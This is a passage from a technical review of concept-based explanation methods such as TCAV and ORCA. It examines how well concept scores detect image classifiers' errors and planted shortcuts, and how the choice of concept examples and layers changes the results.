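If seven of the top ten concepts describe cars and three describe trucks, the answer is "car" with a confidence of 0.7. A rank-aware version gives higher-ranked concepts more weight: the concept ranked i out of K has a weight proportional to log(K + 2 − i). For K = 3, the weights are 0.436, 0.346 and 0.218.

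The nine baselines paired each of three CLIP classifiers with each of three confidence scores. One classifier used the class name, one used several phrasings of the class name, and one (DescCLIP) used the average similarity to the class's concepts. The simplest confidence score was the highest class probability. Nguyen and colleagues focused on the false positive rate, the share of wrong answers that pass when the threshold accepts 95% of right ones.

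The false positive rate fell by 3.7 percentage points on ImageNet (from 72.91% to 69.19%) and by 9 points on EuroSAT, a set of satellite photographs (from 80.24% to 71.29%). These headline results are relative to CLIP using class names and the highest class probability. Compared with DescCLIP, which also uses concepts, the reductions were 2.15 and 6.25 points.

These gains come from different versions of ORCA, the simple one on ImageNet and the rank-aware one on EuroSAT. The rank-aware version did slightly worse than DescCLIP on ImageNet. Simple ORCA and DescCLIP had the same AUC on ImageNet, 0.808, where AUC is the chance that a right answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one. ORCA also changes the answers, raising accuracy on EuroSAT from 41% to 50%, so the methods are not detecting the same set of errors. About seven in ten wrong answers still passed on both datasets.

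ORCA's concept scores resemble presence scores, since both measure how closely an image's representation lines up with a direction. But ORCA's direction comes from CLIP's encoding of a phrase, whereas a CAV comes from a classifier fitted to concept examples. ORCA also computes its answer from the concept scores, so a link between the two is partly built in. With a CAV, that link has to be tested, because the network doesn't use the presence score to produce its answer.

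A phrase's score also may not measure whether the image shows what the phrase describes. *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models* (Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues, 2025) compared images of the same class with a part of the object visible or hidden. For photographs of birds, CLIP's average score for the part was 15.58 when it was visible and 15.61 when it was hidden, but 12.73 for a different class that lacks the part. In half of the trials, the images with the part hidden scored higher. A high score for "humps on back" may therefore show mainly that the image looks like a camel. If so, ORCA measures agreement among many descriptions of the same class, much as the check by Nanda and colleagues does.

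In *FailSAE*, Ma, Liu and Zhu (2026) tested ORCA on a different CLIP network with a harder mix of images, including some they had blurred, corrupted with noise or altered with adversarial attacks. The rank-aware version still reached an AUC of 0.853 on CIFAR-10, but only 0.605 on ImageNet, where 89% of wrong answers passed at the usual threshold.

Their own detector reached 0.814 on ImageNet. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to express each activation as a combination of a few directions from a dictionary of 49,152. A small classifier then predicts errors from the 300 most active directions. The comparison with ORCA is uneven because this detector learned from errors caused by the same corruptions and attacks, while ORCA needs no training. A trained detector without concepts, SuperMentor, reached 0.776, which suggests that the concept directions added a few points at most.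 Many of these directions are also not clearly concepts. Ma and colleagues inspected the 2,458 most strongly active ones and found that only 25.5% responded to images with a shared, class-consistent theme.

### Detecting errors without concepts

Errors can be detected without concepts. *Utilizing Network Properties to Detect Erroneous Inputs* (2020) used hidden activations and output probabilities to separate misclassified, corrupted, out-of-domain and adversarial images from correctly classified ones. *ViLU* (2025) predicted CLIP's errors on 13 datasets with a learned detector.

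Beigelman and Freiman (2026), in *LogitDynamics*, studied how the highest-scoring class changes from layer to layer in a network. They attached a linear classifier to each layer of a vision transformer, a common type of image network, to get class scores. From the last few layers, they recorded the scores of the predicted class and the strongest other classes, how often the highest-scoring class changed, and how early it settled. They then used a linear model to predict from these numbers whether the final answer was wrong.

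They measured success by the area under the precision–recall curve, for which random guessing scores the same as the error rate.

| Dataset | Error rate | LogitDynamics | Uncertainty of the final output (entropy) | Linear classifier on hidden activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.203 | 0.646 | 0.577 | 0.542 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.069 | 0.443 | 0.397 | 0.305 |
| Places365 | 0.445 | 0.723 | 0.704 | 0.574 |

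The last column is the most relevant to CAVs, because a linear classifier that separates the activations of right answers from those of wrong ones is built exactly like a CAV, with "error" as the concept. This classifier did worse than entropy on all three datasets. When Beigelman and Freiman trained the detectors on one dataset and tested them on another, its performance also fell much more than that of LogitDynamics. So in these networks, a direction for "error" learned from one dataset did not reliably detect errors on another.

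These numbers don't show whether LogitDynamics beats ORCA, since the networks and the measures differ. But in every study that directly compared concepts with a good detector that doesn't use them, concepts predicted ordinary errors only slightly better, if at all.

### Unusual inputs and wrong answers

Some researchers use concepts to find inputs outside the training distribution. This is a different task from finding errors, because a network can classify a blurred photograph correctly and an ordinary one wrongly.

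An early hint came in 2017, when Kim and colleagues made two kinds of adversarial image that a network classified as zebras with 99% to 100% confidence. One kind was essentially random noise, and the other was a picture of something else with invisible changes. The images' TCAV scores for a range of concepts were distributed differently from those of real zebras. They suggested storing the usual distribution for each class and raising an alarm when a suspicious image departs from it. They thought this might not be enough for a defence, and gave no detection rate.

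Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026) developed a similar idea in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, training sparse autoencoders on several layers of a network and comparing each input's active directions with the average for the predicted class. With a vision transformer, this method detected unfamiliar content with an average AUC of 0.924 across eight datasets, against 0.894 for the best of seven other methods. They also had a vision-language model judge whether the most active concepts suited each image, and the concepts fitted familiar images better than unfamiliar or corrupted ones. They caution that differences between layers are a diagnostic and don't show where a problem started. They did not test whether a mismatch with the class average predicts a wrong answer on an image that belongs to one of the network's classes.

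Chhetri, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Lacks Concepts*, used a quantity very close to concept sensitivity. For each class they combined the 20 most typical directions of a sparse autoencoder into one vector v. They then added a multiple β of the predicted class's vector to the activation and measured the change in that class's score:

Δ = hₖ(g(x) + βv) − hₖ(g(x)) ≈ β · S(x)

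The change was larger for unfamiliar inputs. The network rescales the activation before its last linear layer, so adding more of v to an activation that already points along v has little effect. If only linear operations followed the layer, Δ would be the same for every input with the same predicted class, and the method could not work.

On retinal scans the AUC was 0.937, compared with 0.902 for the best alternative, and on tissue images it was 0.953, compared with 0.947. On endoscopy images, where training data were scarcer, it was 0.796, compared with 0.841 for an older method. The unfamiliar inputs came from classes absent from the network's training data, so every answer on them was necessarily wrong.

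For these images, high sensitivity to a class's own concepts is a warning sign that the network's answer may be wrong. Taking it as evidence that the network relies on the right features would lead someone to expect a correct answer instead.

### Explaining errors already known

The network for diabetic eye disease graded images from 0 to 4 and often graded mild cases as 2. Kim and colleagues linked this error to the high TCAV score for aneurysms at grade 1, and the doctor they consulted wanted the network to give aneurysms less weight in that grade. For grade 4, the TCAV scores were high for signs that doctors use and low for an unrelated sign.

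The explanation is plausible, but the TCAV score alone does not imply this error. A high TCAV score for grade 1 means that more of the aneurysm concept raises the network's output for grade 1, which by itself would keep mild cases in grade 1. The concept pushes them into grade 2 only if it raises the output for grade 2 by more. This could be tested on single images by checking whether the mild cases with the highest presence scores for aneurysms were the ones the network graded too high. Kim and colleagues did not report such a test.

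CAVs can also help explain a single mistake. In their survey, Lee and colleagues describe a method for finding a weighted sum of CAVs that corrects the answer when added to the activations just before the last linear layer. Finding such a sum is weak evidence about the cause of the mistake. With two classes, any CAV that affects the difference between their scores will correct the answer if the analyst adds or subtracts enough of it. A small correction that uses only one concept would be more informative.

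### How a shortcut passes the check

The concept detectors in Nanda and colleagues' check learn from the same images as the network. If a class appears with a particular background in those images, so do all of its concepts, and the detectors can learn to rely on the background just as the network can.

The effect is easy to calculate for network A, which outputs a₁ + 3a₂ and relies mostly on the background. Suppose an analyst trains a logistic regression to detect the object from the two activations, and accepts the network's answer only when the detector gives the same answer. With plenty of training data in which the background matches the label 95% of the time, the detector approaches the rule a₁ + 1.47a₂. If object and background vary independently in the training data, it approaches a₁ alone.

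| Background in the test data | Detector trained on the same data as the network: answers accepted | Accuracy of those answers | Detector trained on independent backgrounds: answers accepted | Accuracy of those answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the label in 95% of inputs | 97.9% | 96.5% | 80.8% | 99.0% |
| Independent of the label | 84.8% | 59.9% | 51.1% | 84.5% |
| Always the opposite of the label | 70.4% | 3.2% | 18.1% | 12.5% |

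On ordinary test data, the detector that shares the shortcut accepts answers that are right 96.5% of the time and rejects answers that are right 30.1% of the time. That gap is wider than the one Nanda and colleagues found on CIFAR-10. When the background reverses, the detector still accepts 70.4% of the answers, and nearly all of those are wrong. The other detector gives a useful warning in that case by rejecting most answers, but it also rejects many correct ones on ordinary data.

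ORCA can catch errors caused by a shortcut when the shortcut points to several classes at once. Nguyen and colleagues show a picture of a ship that a standard classifier labelled a car with high confidence, apparently because it contained a road. ORCA's confidence was low because concepts for both cars and trucks ranked near the top. If the road had brought up only car concepts, ORCA's confidence would have been high.

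Correct concepts do not guarantee a correct answer either, even in networks designed to predict concepts first and then derive the label from them. *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici et al., 2025) tested such networks by having a person correct the concepts they got wrong. In leading models, these corrections did not improve accuracy as they should on inputs from outside the training distribution. The paper attributes this to leakage, meaning that information other than the named concepts also reaches the part of the network that produces the label.

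The studies also differ in how far their test data departed from the training data, and in whether they measured errors at all.

| Study | Change in the data | What the concept or error score had to detect |
|---|---|---|
| Nanda and colleagues | Adversarial attacks only | Wrong answers on ordinary images; attacks |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Satellite images, which they consider outside CLIP's usual data | Wrong answers |
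| Ma and colleagues | Corruptions and attacks of kinds the detector had trained on | Wrong answers |
| Beigelman and Freiman | Error detector trained on one dataset and tested on another | Wrong answers |
| Karmacharya and colleagues | Unfamiliar content; corrupted or altered images | Unusual inputs |
| Chhetri and colleagues | Classes left out of training | Unusual inputs |

The satellite results come closest to testing whether concept scores predict errors under natural shift, but they have no matching set of familiar images, so they cannot show how much the shift weakened the scores. None of these studies reversed a shortcut and checked whether the concepts still predicted correct answers. That test requires knowing which shortcut a network has learned, and the surest way to know is to build one into the training data.

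## Experiments on networks trained with a known shortcut

Researchers plant a shortcut by adding a mark to the training images of one class, or by choosing the images so that an attribute correlates with the label. They can then test the network on images with the mark, without it, or with it on the wrong class, and count how often the network's answer follows the mark. This is rarely possible with natural data. Badgeley and colleagues showed that their network for hip radiographs relied on some mixture of patient and hospital variables, but they could not take a radiograph and change only the scanner.

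A network does not always learn a shortcut planted in its training data. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) therefore counts a planted sound as a learned shortcut only if the network does significantly better on test recordings that contain the sound than on recordings that do not. Without this check, a low concept score could mean either that the method missed the shortcut or that the network had not learned it.

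### Captions written on photographs

The oldest test of this kind is in the paper that introduced CAVs. Kim and colleagues wrote a caption at the bottom of each photograph in a set of zebras, cabs and cucumbers. They trained four networks, each with a different share of the captions replaced by random words such as "rabbit". The share ranged from none, so that every caption named the right class, to all.

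They measured each network's accuracy on photographs without captions, which should be low if the network had relied on the word "cab" rather than the image of a cab. For each class, they then computed one CAV for the image, from photographs of the class, and one for the caption, from captioned pictures in which they had shuffled all the pixels outside the caption.

The TCAV scores followed the accuracy. For cabs, all four networks relied more on the image than on the caption, even the one whose training captions were always right. The TCAV score for the image was high in all four. For cucumbers, both accuracy without captions and the TCAV score for the image rose with the share of replaced captions.

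This is the most direct support so far for the idea that concept scores can predict accuracy under a stated shift, here the removal of the captions. The evidence is limited to four networks and results for two classes. The concepts were also unusually easy to separate, because shuffling the pixels gives caption examples that contain no recognisable cab. Analysts can seldom make such clean examples for a shortcut they suspect in natural data.

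The accuracy check, which Kim and colleagues call only an approximate ground truth, can also miss a network's reliance on captions. A network might use the caption when there is one and the photograph when there isn't. It would do well on photographs without captions, yet label a cab a cucumber if the caption were "cucumber". Testing on photographs with wrong captions would have revealed this.

Kim and colleagues also showed 50 people saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect the output, and asked how important the image and the caption were to the network. People answered correctly 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and were very confident about as often when wrong as when right. This was a strong argument for TCAV at the time, but Kim and colleagues didn't ask the same people to interpret TCAV scores. They also knew which two concepts to compare because they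 had planted one of them.

### Hospital tags, stripes and blur

Adebayo and colleagues, including Been Kim, who led the TCAV paper, studied the harder case in which the analyst does not know what the shortcut is. They used hand radiographs sorted into five stages of bone age, knee radiographs graded for arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. They planted three signals in the images: a hospital tag reading "MGH", a pair of vertical stripes, and a blurred background. They paired each signal with one class. In the hand radiographs, for example, the tag appeared on images of children before puberty.

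They measured how far a network relied on a signal with what they call the spurious score. For a signal that goes with class j,

spurious score = P(answer is j with the signal added | answer was not j without it)

Suppose a network assigns 100 untagged hand radiographs to stages other than "pre-puberty". If pasting the tag onto them changes 90 of the answers to "pre-puberty", the score is 0.90. Adebayo and colleagues called a network spurious if it scored above 0.85 for one of the signals, and normal if it scored below 0.1 for every signal and every class. They trained five networks with different random seeds for each condition. The cut-offs separate the two groups clearly but exclude networks that rely only partly on a shortcut.

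Three measures then compare the explanations from the two kinds of network.

| Measure | Situation it imitates | Result for TCAV |
|---|---|---|
| Known spurious signal detection | The analyst suspects the signal and tests for it | Detected the tag and the stripes, missed the blur |
| Cause for concern | The analyst tests only ordinary concepts | No significant difference between normal and spurious networks, for any signal |
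| False alarm | The analyst tests a normal network for the signal | No sign of reliance on the signal |

For the hand radiographs, the ordinary concepts were six regions that radiologists inspect: three sets of finger joints, the two bones of the forearm and the wrist. A radiologist annotated 325 images per concept, and Adebayo and colleagues trained each CAV 100 times. They compared the concept rankings of two networks using a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test at a significance level of 0.05. This test measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions.

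The blur result is the most damaging for TCAV because the analyst tested for exactly the right concept in a network known to depend on it. Saliency maps also did badly on the blur, scoring between 0.13 and 0.35, compared with 0.47 to 0.88 for the tag, where 1 is a perfect match with the ideal map. The difficulty is therefore not limited to CAVs, and a low TCAV score for a diffuse signal does not show that the network ignores that signal.

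The worrying result is expected in theory, because two networks can respond identically to the object while only one of them uses the background. A doctor could find the scores for wrists and finger joints sensible and approve a network that relies on hospital tags.

The test found no difference, but it could easily have missed one. If each network contributed one score for each of the six regions, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test would reach significance only with a gap of at least 5/6 between the two cumulative distributions, meaning that the two sets of scores hardly overlap. Pooling the 100 repetitions would supply more numbers, but repetitions on the same images are not independent evidence. If the test pools the concepts, it also ignores which concept has which score, so two networks with their wrist and ulna scores swapped would look the same. The experiment therefore shows only that any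 difference was too small or too irregular for this comparison to detect.

I would put less weight on the false-alarm result.

The paper's table shows no significant difference for this measure. By the paper's definition, that would mean normal and spurious networks gave similar explanations, which indicates a false alarm. Yet the text concludes that TCAV correctly showed no reliance on the shortcut in normal networks. The definitions suit saliency maps better than concept rankings, and the paper does not specify which scores it used in each comparison.

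Automatic concept discovery may not remove the need to guess the shortcut. One such method, ACE, cuts images into pieces and uses groups of similar pieces as concepts. Adebayo and colleagues tried its segmentation step, which isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples and was ineffective for the stripes and the blur.

### What people concluded from the scores

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend using a network that classifies dog breeds, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). They warned one group about possible spurious signals but not the other. Participants saw TCAV scores, saliency maps from a method called SmoothGrad, the most influential training images, or only the network's predictions. The table gives the median ratings.

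| Explanation | Normal network, no warning | Spurious network, no warning | Normal network, warning | Spurious network, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Only people who had both the warning and the TCAV scores rejected the spurious network. Their median was 2, compared with 4 for people who saw only the predictions. Without the warning, no explanation led people to reject the network conclusively.

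People with the warning and TCAV gave the normal network a median rating of only 3, so part of their low rating for the spurious network may reflect general suspicion. With TCAV, the median was one point lower for the spurious network than for the normal one, whether or not people had the warning, and the same was true with SmoothGrad. Medians on a five-point scale are coarse, but these give little reason to think that TCAV helped people tell the two networks apart better than saliency maps did.

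### A larger step along the concept vector

TCAV may miss some shortcuts because it relies on the gradient. In *Robust Semantic Interpretability*, Pfau and colleagues (2021) replaced the gradient with a step of fixed size α along the CAV and measured the change in the class score. Chhetri and colleagues later used the same kind of step to detect unfamiliar images. A step can reveal an effect that the gradient misses when the output is flat around the input but changes further away. In the earlier example with 3·tanh(5a₂), the sensitivity to the background was 0.003, but moving a₂ from −1 to +1 raises the output by 6. If only linear operations follow the layer, the step gives no more information than the gradient. The analyst must also choose α, and too large a step produces activations that no real image would produce.

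For their second alteration, Pfau and colleagues replace Kim and colleagues' t-test for significance with a permutation test. The t-test treats repeated training runs as separate evidence although the runs share their concept images, so with enough runs even a trivial effect becomes significant. In the permutation test, Pfau and colleagues shuffle the labels of the concept examples, learn new vectors, and check whether the real concept's score stands out from the scores of these meaningless vectors.

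They tested the method on Fashion-MNIST clothing images to which they had added artificial textures. This let them change an image's texture without changing the garment and measure the effect on the network's output. They compared these effects with the concept scores using rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and about 0 when they are unrelated. This is a harder test than detecting one planted mark, because the score has to put effects of different sizes in the right order.

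For a second test, they planted a bias in the contrast of images from CAMELYON16, a collection of tissue slides used for detecting cancer.

In *Hide and Seek*, Tokas, Nair and colleagues (2026) found weak agreement between TCAV scores and the measured effect of a concept in photographs without planted shortcuts. They blacked out the part of an image that showed the concept and recorded how much the probability of the class fell. Across three networks, the rank correlation between this drop and the TCAV score was 0.19 to 0.32 on CelebA faces and 0.03 to 0.12 on COCO-Stuff, a set of everyday scenes. Their own method reached 0.42 to 0.62 on CelebA and 0.26 to 0.34 on COCO-Stuff, but it also works by hiding the concept, so the comparison favours it. They acknowledge this similarity and ran an additional experiment to address it.

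The numbers may be lower on COCO-Stuff because its concept examples came from another collection, while those for CelebA came from the same dataset as the test images. Blacking out a region is also a cruder change than swapping a texture, because the network has not seen such black patches before. Planted shortcuts avoid this problem because the experimenter has both versions of the image.

### Shortcuts that the network never learned

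The experiments up to 2022 used convolutional networks and TCAV in roughly its original form, and they concentrated on missed shortcuts. Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, more closely examined the opposite error, which is to report a shortcut that the network doesn't use. They trained ten networks on a skin-cancer dataset, inserting an artificial microscope lens into a different share of the melanoma images for each network, from 0% to 90%. The more often the lens appeared in training, the more of the network's accuracy depended on it.

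They then examined the network that had never seen the lens, using data in which the lens was correlated with melanoma. A sound method should give the lens no importance, however strong the correlation. They expressed each method's scores as percentages of the total over 18 concepts and classes, so an even split would give each concept or class about 5.6%. As the correlation rose from 0.30 to 0.94, a linear classifier's score for the lens increased to as much as 12%. The lens's scores from ordinary CAVs and pattern CAVs stayed high and fluctuated.

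A second test used a timestamp that appeared in no training set. In the network trained with the lens in 40% of melanoma images, the timestamp's value was about 9% with pattern CAVs, but with ordinary CAVs it varied from 0.5% to 11% when the data used for the examination changed slightly.

A biased CAV would explain these false alarms. If the lens appears mainly on melanomas, the vector for "lens" points partly towards melanoma, so a melanoma network will respond to it. Adebayo and colleagues reported a low false-alarm rate for TCAV, but the two findings need not conflict, because Rane and colleagues deliberately tied the artifact to the class in the examples.

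The paper's own method, ICON, divides the variance of a layer's activations among all the concepts and the label together, and assigns shared variance to whichever contributes most. It assigned less than 1% of the variance to the lens in the last two layers of the clean network and less than 1% to the timestamp. Across the ten networks, its score for the lens in the final output rose from about 0% to 43%. The CAV methods showed only subtle and inconsistent differences between the clean network and the one trained with the lens in 40% of melanoma images.

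Rane and colleagues also used simulated images, for which they knew how much of each layer's variance every concept caused. They scored each method's error from 0 (exact recovery) to 1 (complete disagreement). ICON's error was 0.34 and 0.22 in the two layers before the output, while the best of seven other methods, which included both kinds of CAV, had errors of 0.52 and 0.39. The comparison favours ICON because ICON estimates this share of variance, whereas TCAV is meant to measure a concept's effect on the output. A concept can account for much of a layer's variance without affecting the answer. The skin-cancer tests are fairer to CAVs, because a network cannot have learned to rely on an artifact that was absent from its training data.

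### Where the shortcut sits in the network

CAV tests examine one layer at a time, so it matters whether a shortcut is located in a particular layer. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, studied this without CAVs. They divided each network into six blocks and trained some blocks on clean images and the others on images with a planted shortcut. They trained both sets of blocks at the same time and on the same sequence of examples, apart from the shortcut.

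Their procedure separates two ways in which early blocks can contribute to the extra errors. In one arrangement, the early blocks learn from clean images and the later ones from images with the shortcut. If this network makes far fewer errors than one trained entirely with the shortcut, the early blocks of the entirely shortcut-trained network must have been supplying the shortcut, which the researchers call encoding. In the reverse arrangement, the early blocks learn from images with the shortcut and the later ones from clean images. Any errors beyond those of a network trained only on clean images show that the early blocks have lost information about the object, which the researchers call forgetting.

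The table gives results for a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet. On average, a version with the planted shortcut replaced the clean version of 127 in every 128 training images. The errors are for test images in which the shortcut does not predict the label.

| Planted shortcut | Error, clean training | Error, training with shortcut | Block that adds most to encoding | Forgetting added by the last layer |
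|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit in the corner of CIFAR-10 images | 4.3% | 25.3% | Fourth (45.6%) | 76.1% |
| Background in Waterbirds | 2.1% | 18.2% | Fifth (35.4%) | 67.0% |
| Gender with hair colour in CelebA | 5.9% | 19.4% | Fifth (64.5%) | 80.2% |

No single block accounted for a shortcut. On CIFAR-10, the six blocks' separate contributions to encoding in this network added up to about 144%, and their contributions to forgetting to only about 11%, so the blocks' effects depend on one another. In DeiT-Ti, a small vision transformer, the second and third blocks did most of the encoding for the digit, while the fifth did most of it for gender. Dataset and architecture together explained more than 80% of the variation in where encoding took place. A layer that works well for detecting one planted shortcut may therefore work poorly for another.

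When every block except the last linear layer learned from images with the digit, and that last layer learned from clean images, only about 24% of the extra error remained, which puts the error near 9% instead of 25%. The earlier blocks had therefore kept most of the information about the objects in a form that a linear classifier could read, although the complete network was not using it properly. A CAV for the object could be highly accurate in such a network, so it would be a mistake to treat that accuracy as a sign of generalisation.

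When the first five blocks learned from clean images instead, and the last layer from images with the digit, the network made almost no extra errors. Clean training had evidently left little of the digit for the last layer to use. This fits what Rane and colleagues saw in their clean network, where the microscope lens was visible in the early layers but had largely disappeared from the later ones. For a shortcut of this kind, finding the concept in a late layer is a stronger reason to suspect that the network relies on it than finding it in an early layer.

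### How planted shortcuts differ from natural ones

Planting a shortcut lets experimenters test whether a method detects a shortcut they know is present and avoids reporting one they know is absent. They cannot test either as firmly with natural data. The results for the blur and the unseen microscope lens are therefore strong evidence against using CAV scores as a general safety check, because the method failed even though the experimenters knew the right answer and had supplied the right concept.

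Successes with planted shortcuts carry over less well to natural ones. An experimenter can paste a hospital tag onto any radiograph, so examples of the concept "tag" need not have anything else in common. Natural shortcuts are seldom so easy to separate from other features. In the hip study, the scanner, the department and the urgency of the order were correlated with one another and with the patient's condition, so an analyst collecting examples of one would have collected examples of the others too.

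Planted shortcuts also tend to be stronger and simpler than natural ones. A tag that marks one class, or a digit that nearly always matches the label, gives the network an easy rule, whereas a natural shortcut may consist of many weak cues that each shift the answer slightly. The CelebA shortcut is closer to a natural one because Tsoy and Konstantinov planted it by selecting real photographs, without altering them. Natural shortcuts can also carry real information. An urgent order, for example, may reflect a doctor's well-founded suspicion of a fracture. Whether the network should use that information depends on what the hospital wants from the network, and can't be determined from a spurious score.

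Most of these experiments also tested whether a score reveals a shortcut, which is easier than predicting how much accuracy the network will lose. The useful design for testing such predictions is a series of networks that rely progressively more on the shortcut, such as the four caption networks or the ten melanoma networks. TCAV performed best on the caption networks, using concept examples that the experimenters had made for the purpose.

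## How the choice of concept examples changes the result

Kim and colleagues made their caption examples specially, but most analysts have to use whatever labelled collection exists. The choice of concept examples does not affect a network's accuracy on a given test set. If an analyst keeps the network and the test inputs fixed, swaps one set of concept examples for another and gets a different score, the difference comes from the measurement, not from a change in how well the network generalises.

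### One network, two collections of concept images

Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, compared CAVs learned from different sets of concept images in a ResNet-18 that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene. They took the concept images from ADE20k (19,733 images) and Pascal (10,103 images), two collections with labels for objects and their parts. For each of 32 fairly common concepts, they learned one CAV from each collection and measured the cosine similarity of the two, which is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

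| Concept | AUC of the ADE20k vector | AUC of the Pascal vector | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling | 0.966 | 0.930 | 0.267 |
| Box | 0.830 | 0.801 | 0.086 |
| Pole | 0.890 | 0.793 | 0.059 |
| Bag | 0.794 | 0.754 | 0.006 |
| Rock | 0.926 | 0.828 | −0.024 |
| Average | 0.920 | 0.881 | 0.087 |

The paper's text gives the average similarity as 0.078 instead of 0.087, but the two vectors are about 85 degrees apart either way. Two random directions in a layer of 512 activations typically have a cosine about 0.04 above or below zero. Yet each vector recognised its concept well within its own collection, so an analyst who had only one of them could not have detected the difference from CAV accuracy.

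Some of this disagreement may be noise. *FastCAV* fitted CAVs with support vector machines, a common method, keeping the same 60 concept images and changing only the 60 random images. The average cosine similarity between the resulting vectors ranged from only 0.22 to 0.45 across seven networks, although accuracy was still 0.81 to 0.93. The layers had between 140,000 and 900,000 activations on average, and in a space that large, many directions separate 120 images. Ramaswamy and colleagues had thousands of training images, which should reduce the noise. Comparing CAVs from two halves of ADE20k would show how much noise remains.

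Two other explanation methods also gave different results with the two collections. One used the labelled concepts to predict the network's answers. For ice hockey arenas, the most important concepts were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard with ADE20k, but plaything and road with Pascal. The other labelled single neurons with the concept that activated them most. Of 123 neurons, 60 got very different labels, including one labelled "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal.

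Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that the collections differ too much in what they contain. Dogs, for example, appear in 12.0% of Pascal images and 0.5% of ADE20k images. They recommend concept images whose distribution resembles the network's training data. This advice has a drawback for predicting accuracy under shift, because such images probably contain the training data's shortcuts too. A CAV learned from them can tilt towards the background, as in the earlier worked example. An analyst could still use such images but balance the suspected shortcut, though this requires labels for it.

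### Concepts that are harder to recognise than the class

If a network recognises bathrooms by their toilets, it should recognise toilets at least as well as bathrooms. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested this using normalised average precision, which measures how many detections are correct across all thresholds and adjusts for how rare the target is. In Broden, a large collection that includes ADE20k and Pascal, the median was 7.6% for concepts and 37.5% for scene classes. In CUB, a set of bird photographs with labelled attributes, the median was 2.3% for attributes and 65.9% for species.

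One explanation of "bathroom" used the concepts toilet, shower, countertop, bathtub and screen door. Bathrooms scored 43.3% for how easily they could be recognised, while the five concepts scored between 9.6% and 39.9%. In all ten scene classes examined this way, at least one of the five most important concepts was harder to recognise than the scene.

The comparison somewhat favours the scenes, because their scores came from a network trained to recognise scenes, while the concept scores came from linear classifiers on the features of an ImageNet network. A network trained to find toilets would presumably do better. But the low scores are still a problem for CAVs, which also come from linear classifiers on features learned for another task. A classifier that cannot find toilets reliably may learn to detect bathrooms instead. Its "toilet" vector would then raise the score for bathrooms whether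 or not the network used toilets to recognise them.

### Position, layer and related concepts

Nicolson and colleagues created Elements, a synthetic dataset, to study CAVs on a task where they knew which concepts mattered. Each image contains several small objects, and the experimenter controls their colour, brightness, size, shape, texture and position. A class such as "striped triangles" depends only on whether the image contains a striped triangle, so a network with high accuracy has to use both texture and shape.

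Their misleading result for red came from one of three versions of Elements. They trained a network on each version and compared the CAVs for red and triangle. When all combinations of colour, shape and texture were equally likely, the two vectors had no positive association. When only triangles could be red, their cosine similarity was slightly positive. When red and triangle always occurred together, the two vectors were almost as similar as repeated CAVs for the same concept, as one would expect if perfectly correlated concepts cannot be told apart.

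Vectors for concepts that exclude each other often had negative similarity. An object can have only one colour, so the vector for red also pointed away from blue and green. A class could therefore get a high TCAV score for red because blue counts against that class.

A CAV can also depend on where the concept appears in the examples. In a convolutional network, a layer's activations form a rough map of the image, with D numbers at each position (i, j). Nicolson and colleagues arranged the entries of the CAV in the same way and calculated its length at each position:

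norm(i, j) = √(v(i, j, 1)² + … + v(i, j, D)²)

Where this norm is close to zero, the network's gradient has almost no effect on the concept sensitivity. When all the examples showed the concept on the left, the norms were large on the left and near zero on the right. For the class "striped triangles on the left", CAVs for stripes on the left had high TCAV scores, while the scores of CAVs for stripes on the right often did not differ significantly from those of random CAVs. Both results are correct for this class, but an analyst who had only examples with stripes on the right might conclude that the network ignores stripes.

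The choice of layer matters as well. Suppose f is the part of the network between two layers, and v₁ and v₂ are the CAVs for one concept in the earlier and later layer. The vectors have the same effect only if

f(a + v₁) = f(a) + v₂

for every activation a. Nicolson and colleagues proved that this requires f to be a linear function plus a function that repeats exactly with every step of v₁. A real network is unlikely to have this form, so CAVs from different layers generally test different versions of a concept.

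To measure how often the conclusions conflict, they counted the layers in which the TCAV score was above the average for random CAVs. If q is the share of such layers,

consistency = |2q − 1|

The score is 1 if all layers agree on the direction of the effect, 0.5 if six out of eight do, and 0 if they split evenly. It averaged 0.841 on Elements and 0.868 for a ResNet-50 tested with 6 ImageNet classes and 16 concepts. Most layers agreed, but 23% of the scores on Elements and 14% on ImageNet were 0.5 or lower. In one network, the concept "cross" appeared to count for the class "solid red squares" in one layer and against it in the next, although CAV accuracy for shapes was above 93% in every layer.

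### Changing the images without the concept

A CAV also depends on which images are used as examples without the concept. Nicolson and colleagues found this with a ResNet-50 that detects melanoma with an AUC of 0.91. They used 70 images for each concept, such as irregular streaks or regular vascular structures. When the comparison images were random, CAV accuracy for the medical concepts was only 50% to 65%. Accuracy rose to between 60% and 75% when they used images in which experts had marked the feature as absent.

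Accuracy improved, but concepts with opposite meanings now often had the most similar vectors. The CAV for regular vascular structures, for example, had a cosine similarity of 0.11 with the CAV for irregular vascular structures, and zero or less with every other concept's CAV. The two CAVs used the same "absent" images, so both probably represented whether vessels were visible more than whether they were regular.

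Nicolson and colleagues concluded that neither set of medical CAVs could give meaningful TCAV scores, even though the scores looked convincing. Irregular features had high scores for malignant lesions, as a dermatologist would expect. Many scores agreed across layers, and the scores were similar with either set of comparison images. A plausible score is therefore weak evidence that a CAV represents the right concept, even when it agrees across layers.

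The attack on a ResNet-18 in *Concept activation vectors* operated on activations, not images, so it does not show how often an ordinary set of non-concept images would distort a score.

### Small changes to the concept images

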